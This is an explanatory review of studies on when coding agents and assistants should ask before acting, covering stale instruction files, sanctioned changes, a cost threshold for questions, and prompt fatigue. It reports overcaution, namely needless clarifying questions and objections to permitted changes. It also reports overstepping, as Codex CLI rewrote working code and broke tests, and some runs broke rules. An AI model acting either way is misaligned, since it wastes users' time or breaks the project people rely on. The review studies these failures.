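Many coding agents start every session by reading an instruction file in which developers record the project's conventions. If the team changes a convention but forgets to update the file, the agent receives the old rule as a current instruction. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had not changed since they were added.

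Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file required the print command for progress messages, while the code used a logging system. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project. In half the runs, the user's own instruction file contained an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

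| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

The sentence raised agreement with the code by 87 percentage points. Without it, Claude Code usually reported the conflict and followed the file anyway. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of them the project's original tests then failed.

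The agents reported conflicts in their final replies, after the work was done. They ran unattended, so the study doesn't show whether they would have asked first if someone had been there to answer.

All 40 of Xu and Wu's projects contained a conflict, so their study can't provide a false-alarm rate. This matters because their prompt also told agents to report inconsistencies, and a similar prompt by He and colleagues made models question many sound instructions. Xu and Wu could have run the same projects with files that matched the code and counted the conflicts agents reported. A harder control would be a file that calls for `print` only in command-line scripts, in a project that uses logging everywhere else.

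An earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), included rules on which the written standard and the code agreed. Agents followed the standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials, and also followed the rules that matched the code. But the study scored agents on which convention they used, so an agent could have complained about a matching rule and still passed.

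Mohammadi and colleagues also removed every fact that a task required and found large differences between models. Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in 8 of 8 runs, Claude Sonnet in 2 of 8 and GPT-5 in none. If a compaction deletes the record of a cancelled rule, the false-alarm rate may likewise depend on the model.

### A task that openly overrides past practice

In the stale-file study, nobody told the agent which source was current. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a clearer case, a sanctioned change in code that the user announces. The agent had to add a seventh file to a small web application whose six existing files all followed one pattern, such as returning each task's identifier as a number. In one condition, the user asked for the new file to return identifiers as text and said that this took precedence over the existing files.

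With this rule, the agents adopted the new pattern and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs, compared with none of 60 without guidance. In a second experiment, the rule worked in all 60 runs when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in the instruction file. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file succeeded in 117 of 120 runs.

Zhu and colleagues didn't record whether the agents flagged anything, but their results limit how often one kind of false alarm, stopping to ask a question, can have occurred. An agent that stopped to ask would have delivered no code, and the run would have counted as a failure. Only four of these 300 runs failed, and in the three failures they describe, the agent did deliver code, so at most one run can have ended in a question. Some of the successful agents may still have added a remark about breaking with past practice.

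When a code example showed the new pattern without stating that it took priority, models followed it in only 38 of 60 runs. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did for identifiers. The request to set backup retention to 90 days is similar because it doesn't mention the earlier 30. Models differ in whether they treat a new value as canceling an old one, and so do benchmark designers.

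These results are encouraging for sanctioned changes, but the test conditions were easy. The permission was in the request or in a file that the software loads automatically, so compaction could not have removed it. The old pattern was also only a habit visible in the code, and nobody had told the agent that identifiers must be numbers.

### Changing the record and keeping the request

A long-project test can extend the earlier pair of histories that share the request "Back up the customer database to Virginia". The request comes in week ten, and the versions differ in what happened to the EU rule after week one and in where the assistant can find that information.

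| Version | What the assistant can find in week ten | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | The EU rule in the notes | Ask and wait |
| Early sanction | A message from week two that drops the rule | Make the backup |
| Late sanction | The same message, from the day before | Make the backup |
| Summary only | One line in the latest summary: "EU rule dropped in week five" | Make the backup |
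| Stale file | That line, and a project file that still contains the EU rule | Make the backup, and perhaps mention the file |
| Lost sanction | The EU rule in the notes, and no trace of the cancellation | Ask and wait, given this record |

The early and late versions should contain the same total work, so that only the position of the message changes. To add length without adding decisions, a tester can have the user type only "Continue.", as the user does at each turn in one condition of *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026). *Harness-IF* (2026) moves a rule between the system prompt, a project file and the user's message while keeping its meaning fixed, and a tester can move the cancellation of a rule in the same way.

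If the team approved a conflicting instruction but the notes omit the approval, a model's question about the conflict needs two scores. The question is a false alarm when judged by what the team decided, which is the score that matters to the user, but it is correct when judged by the record. Reporting only the first score would count a fault in the notes as the model's error, while reporting only the second would leave out a nuisance that users experience.

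A rule that the team replaces twice shows which version of it the assistant has kept. Suppose customer data had to stay in the EU from week one, in Canada from week three and in the US from week six. In week ten, the tester asks for a backup to each place in separate copies of the project:

| Rule the assistant applies | Virginia | Montreal | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU only (week one) | Objects | Objects | Proceeds |
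| Canada only (week three) | Objects | Proceeds | Objects |
| US only (week six, correct) | Proceeds | Objects | Objects |

The Virginia request alone would show a false alarm but not its cause. To help find the cause, a test could also have someone without authority repeat an old rule after its replacement, for instance in a status report that still describes the site as hosted in the EU. In the purchasing histories by Cerruti and colleagues, an outdated permission came back into effect in 0.5% of cases when nobody repeated it and 17.5% when it was repeated twice. An outdated restriction might return in the same way, but they didn't test that.

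### Restoring the record

The tester can separate lost information from over-caution by rerunning each control item from the same point with a better record, as Chu did. Two useful replacements are the full history and a short, correct list of the decisions in force. For example, an assistant might object to 30 of 100 control items with its own notes, 12 with the full history and 4 with the correct list.

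- The drop from 30 to 12 comes from information that the notes lost or distorted.
- The drop from 12 to 4 comes from the difficulty of working out the current rules from a long history.
- The last 4 are over-caution, because the assistant had the answer in front of it.

These are net figures, since a few items may change in the other direction, so the tester should publish the result for each item.

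Access to the full history doesn't ensure that models apply permissions correctly. When Cerruti and colleagues gave their executors the complete raw history, the executors carried out only 73% of the authorised cybersecurity requests and 34% of the unauthorised ones. The same models made no mistakes with a correct summary. On Chu's development tasks, successors with the full history asked for confirmation in 70% of runs, compared with 2% when the summary stated the true permission.

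The conflict items also need reruns with the record restored. In Chu's held-out test, writing the true permission into the summary removed most of the questions, but the number of runs that broke a rule rose from 8 to 18 out of 148. A tester who restored the record only for control items would see false alarms fall but miss the new violations.

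## What needless questions cost the people who use assistants

A 5% false-alarm rate could be excellent or intolerable, depending on how much each needless question burdens users and how much harm an unmentioned conflict would do.

### A threshold set by two costs

Let p be the probability, given everything the assistant can see, that a request really conflicts with a standing decision. If the assistant asks, it wastes the user's time whenever there is no conflict, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it proceeds, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Asking is cheaper when

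(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

This treats a justified question as free. It takes time to answer too, and subtracting that time from C(miss) corrects for it.

Suppose the booking team has decided to write dates with the day first, and someone asks for a report in a layout that may put the month first. In this invented example, answering a needless question takes the team two minutes, and fixing the dates if the assistant gets them wrong takes three. The assistant should therefore ask only if the probability of a conflict is above 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two figures, so any unit would work in place of minutes.

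Moving customer data to Virginia by mistake could easily take 40 hours (2,400 minutes) to sort out, between deleting the copies, consulting lawyers and writing to customers. The threshold then falls to 2/2,402, or about 1 in 1,200, so the assistant should ask about the transfer on even a very slight suspicion.

The time lost to a needless question also varies. An agent that is working overnight and stops until morning loses eight hours, which raises the thresholds to 99% for the dates and 17% for the transfer. An agent that sets the transfer aside and does other work avoids most of that loss.

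Counting the burden on users can also reverse the ranking of models. The table compares the three imaginary models from earlier, and a fourth that never asks questions, on the project with 20 conflicts in 1,000 requests.

| Assistant | Needless questions | Missed conflicts | Total cost if the conflicts concern date formats | Total cost if they concern customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 20 | 1 hour | 800 hours |
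| Careful | 98 | 4 | 3.5 hours | 163 hours |
| Eager | 588 | 1 | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| Always asks | 980 | 0 | 33 hours | 33 hours |

Careful has the highest d′ but never the lowest total, because it applies one threshold to everything. With the same sensitivity, it could lower both totals by asking readily about data and rarely about dates. Real projects contain both kinds of decision, so testers should report false alarms separately for conflicts with minor consequences and conflicts with serious ones. Readers can then apply their own weights.

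The 33 hours in the last row rest on a generous assumption, that the team reads all 1,000 questions properly.

### Questions change how people read the answer

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the people who answer them. In the experiment, 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. Half got an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

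One of the three answers was correct, and each of the others broke a requirement shown on the screen. For the smart lock, the brief required installation within a week. A faulty answer could recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers where the person named the mistake | 38% | 30% |
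| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Mental demand of judging the answer (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The differences in naming the mistake, mental demand, and general trust weren't statistically significant. But people who had answered questions felt better understood, saw less need to double-check, and accepted more answers of both kinds.

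The measures used for models also work for these users, if asking for a change counts as an objection. Without questions, people objected to 61% of the faulty answers and 39% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of 0. With questions, the rates were 48% and 24%, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.4. The questions seem to have made people less ready to object, without making them worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. This reading is rough because people also asked for changes to correct answers that didn't suit their taste, and the questions removed some of those cases.

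People who had answered the assistant's questions were worse at finding mistakes in the parts of its answer that those questions had covered. They named 23% of the mistakes there and 37% elsewhere. In the booking project, a question about which backup format to use might make the user less likely to notice that the backup is going to Virginia.

These results don't show how needless questions affect people, because Zheng and colleagues chose questions that could affect the recommendation. Participants rated them at nearly 8 out of 10 for usefulness. A needless question might irritate people instead of reassuring them. The study also lasted only three decisions, too few for anyone to tire of being asked.

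### Telling agents to ask more or less

If developers could control how many questions an assistant asks by adding a sentence to the prompt, they could choose the level that users prefer. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tried this with agents that book flights, restaurants and other services. A scripted user leaves standing instructions, including when to ask, and the benchmark labels every question as necessary or unnecessary under those instructions. A booking succeeds only if the agent chooses the right option, shares only the personal details it is allowed to share, stays within its authority and reports truthfully.

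In this setting, a simple rule-based program that asked exactly the required questions succeeded in every episode. A second, which asked before every step, also succeeded every time but asked the user an average of 2.12 unnecessary questions per episode. A third never asked and succeeded in 51% of episodes.

Liu then gave two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 9B, prompts that told them either to ask when unsure or not to bother the user. These prompts changed the number of unnecessary questions by at most 0.3 per episode. Discouraging questions lowered success by about four percentage points in each model. Encouraging questions raised success by three and four points, which could be due to chance. A checklist of what the agent had to get right helped more, adding nine points for Gemma and five for Qwen.

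These effects are much smaller than the one He and colleagues produced by telling GPT-4o to look for contradictions. One likely reason is that the basic prompt in SovereignPA-Bench already included the user's rules for asking questions and a reminder that every question interrupts, so another sentence could change less.

Across 17 open-weight models, those that succeeded more often asked fewer unnecessary questions (a rank correlation of −0.67). Part of this correlation comes from very small models that repeated the same question until they ran out of steps, but without the two worst of these it was still −0.61. A more capable model can therefore succeed more often and ask fewer unnecessary questions, as a higher d′ would predict. Even the best model, Gemma 4 31B, did not ask 18% of the questions it should have asked.

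The test does not simulate users getting tired of questions. Liu reports success and unnecessary questions separately, arguing that only users can decide how many interruptions they would accept to prevent one leaked detail.

### When people stop heeding warnings

Clinics have long used software that interrupts people with warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of alerts to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as notices that a vaccine was due, and accepted 19% of them. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

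These are comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that the volume of reminders caused the neglect. Neglect may also cause some of the repeats, since a clinician who ignores a reminder is likely to see it again. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. If that holds for assistants, the number and repetition of questions matter more than how long the user has been receiving them.

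Clinicians disregard warnings about drug allergies more often than reminders. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of research, reports that clinicians override over 90% of these warnings. It also cites a study of two large medical centres where the share rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Many overrides are justified, so these figures don't measure carelessness. But a doctor who correctly dismisses nine warnings may dismiss a valid tenth out of habit.

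The closest figures for AI assistants come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

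The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the result to argue for its own product, an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement doesn't give the rate at which the checker blocked harmless commands, so the 89% may partly reflect a tendency to block commands of any kind.

The cost rule can allow for inattentive users. If the user acts on only a share r of the justified questions, the assistant should ask when

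p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + r × C(miss)].

When r is 5%, the threshold for moving customer data rises from 0.08% to 1.6%. In the earlier table, a team whose assistant always asks would lose about 790 hours on customer data instead of 33, hardly better than if it never asked. A needless question therefore wastes more than the two minutes it takes to answer if it also makes the user less likely to read the next one.

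Users may pay more attention to a question about a conflict than to a permission prompt, because the question can state the decision they need to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently read some requests more closely than others.

### What developers publish about asking

Developers publish little about how often their deployed assistants stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares rates but doesn't give the share of all turns that end in a question. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval (11%).

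No category in the list covers conflicts with an earlier decision. Claude did the classifying itself, and Anthropic concedes that some of the questions may be unnecessary. The same data include some sanctioned changes, as 5% of users' interruptions were to change the requirements partway through a task. That figure leaves out changes users make in ordinary messages, so it can't show how common sanctioned changes are.

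Under the companies' written guidance, whether an assistant should ask depends on the situation. In its published constitution for Claude models, Anthropic tells them to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It lists asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault, alongside refusing reasonable requests. Claude is also meant to weigh how severe and how reversible a harm would be.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

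All of this is compatible with the cost rule, which also calls for more questions when a mistake would be serious. But a tester can't take a pass mark from these passages, because none of them specifies how likely a conflict must be before the model should ask, or how many needless questions are too many.

### How many questions one silent error is worth

Some users would accept many questions to avoid one silent error. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts, and 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. The booking team's figures can support this preference, since one mistaken transfer costs as much as 1,200 needless questions. Users can also see that a question is needless and complain about it, while a silent breach may go unnoticed for months.

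The opposing view is that frequent questions get people into the habit of approving without reading. In the same survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One practitioner complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and automatic approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval does no harm, but they do show that some people who tire of prompts switch them off altogether.

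For routine permission prompts, the second view has better support, because many users don't read them and an unread prompt doesn't protect anyone. This may not hold for rare questions about serious conflicts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Users may therefore be more likely to pay attention to a question about customer data if the assistant doesn't also ask about date formats, which would give both camps most of what they want.

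Users who stop approving each step may still supervise the assistant by interrupting it. According to Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works when the user can see that something is going wrong. It offers little protection when the user has forgotten an earlier decision, because someone who doesn't remember the EU rule has no reason to interrupt a backup to Virginia.
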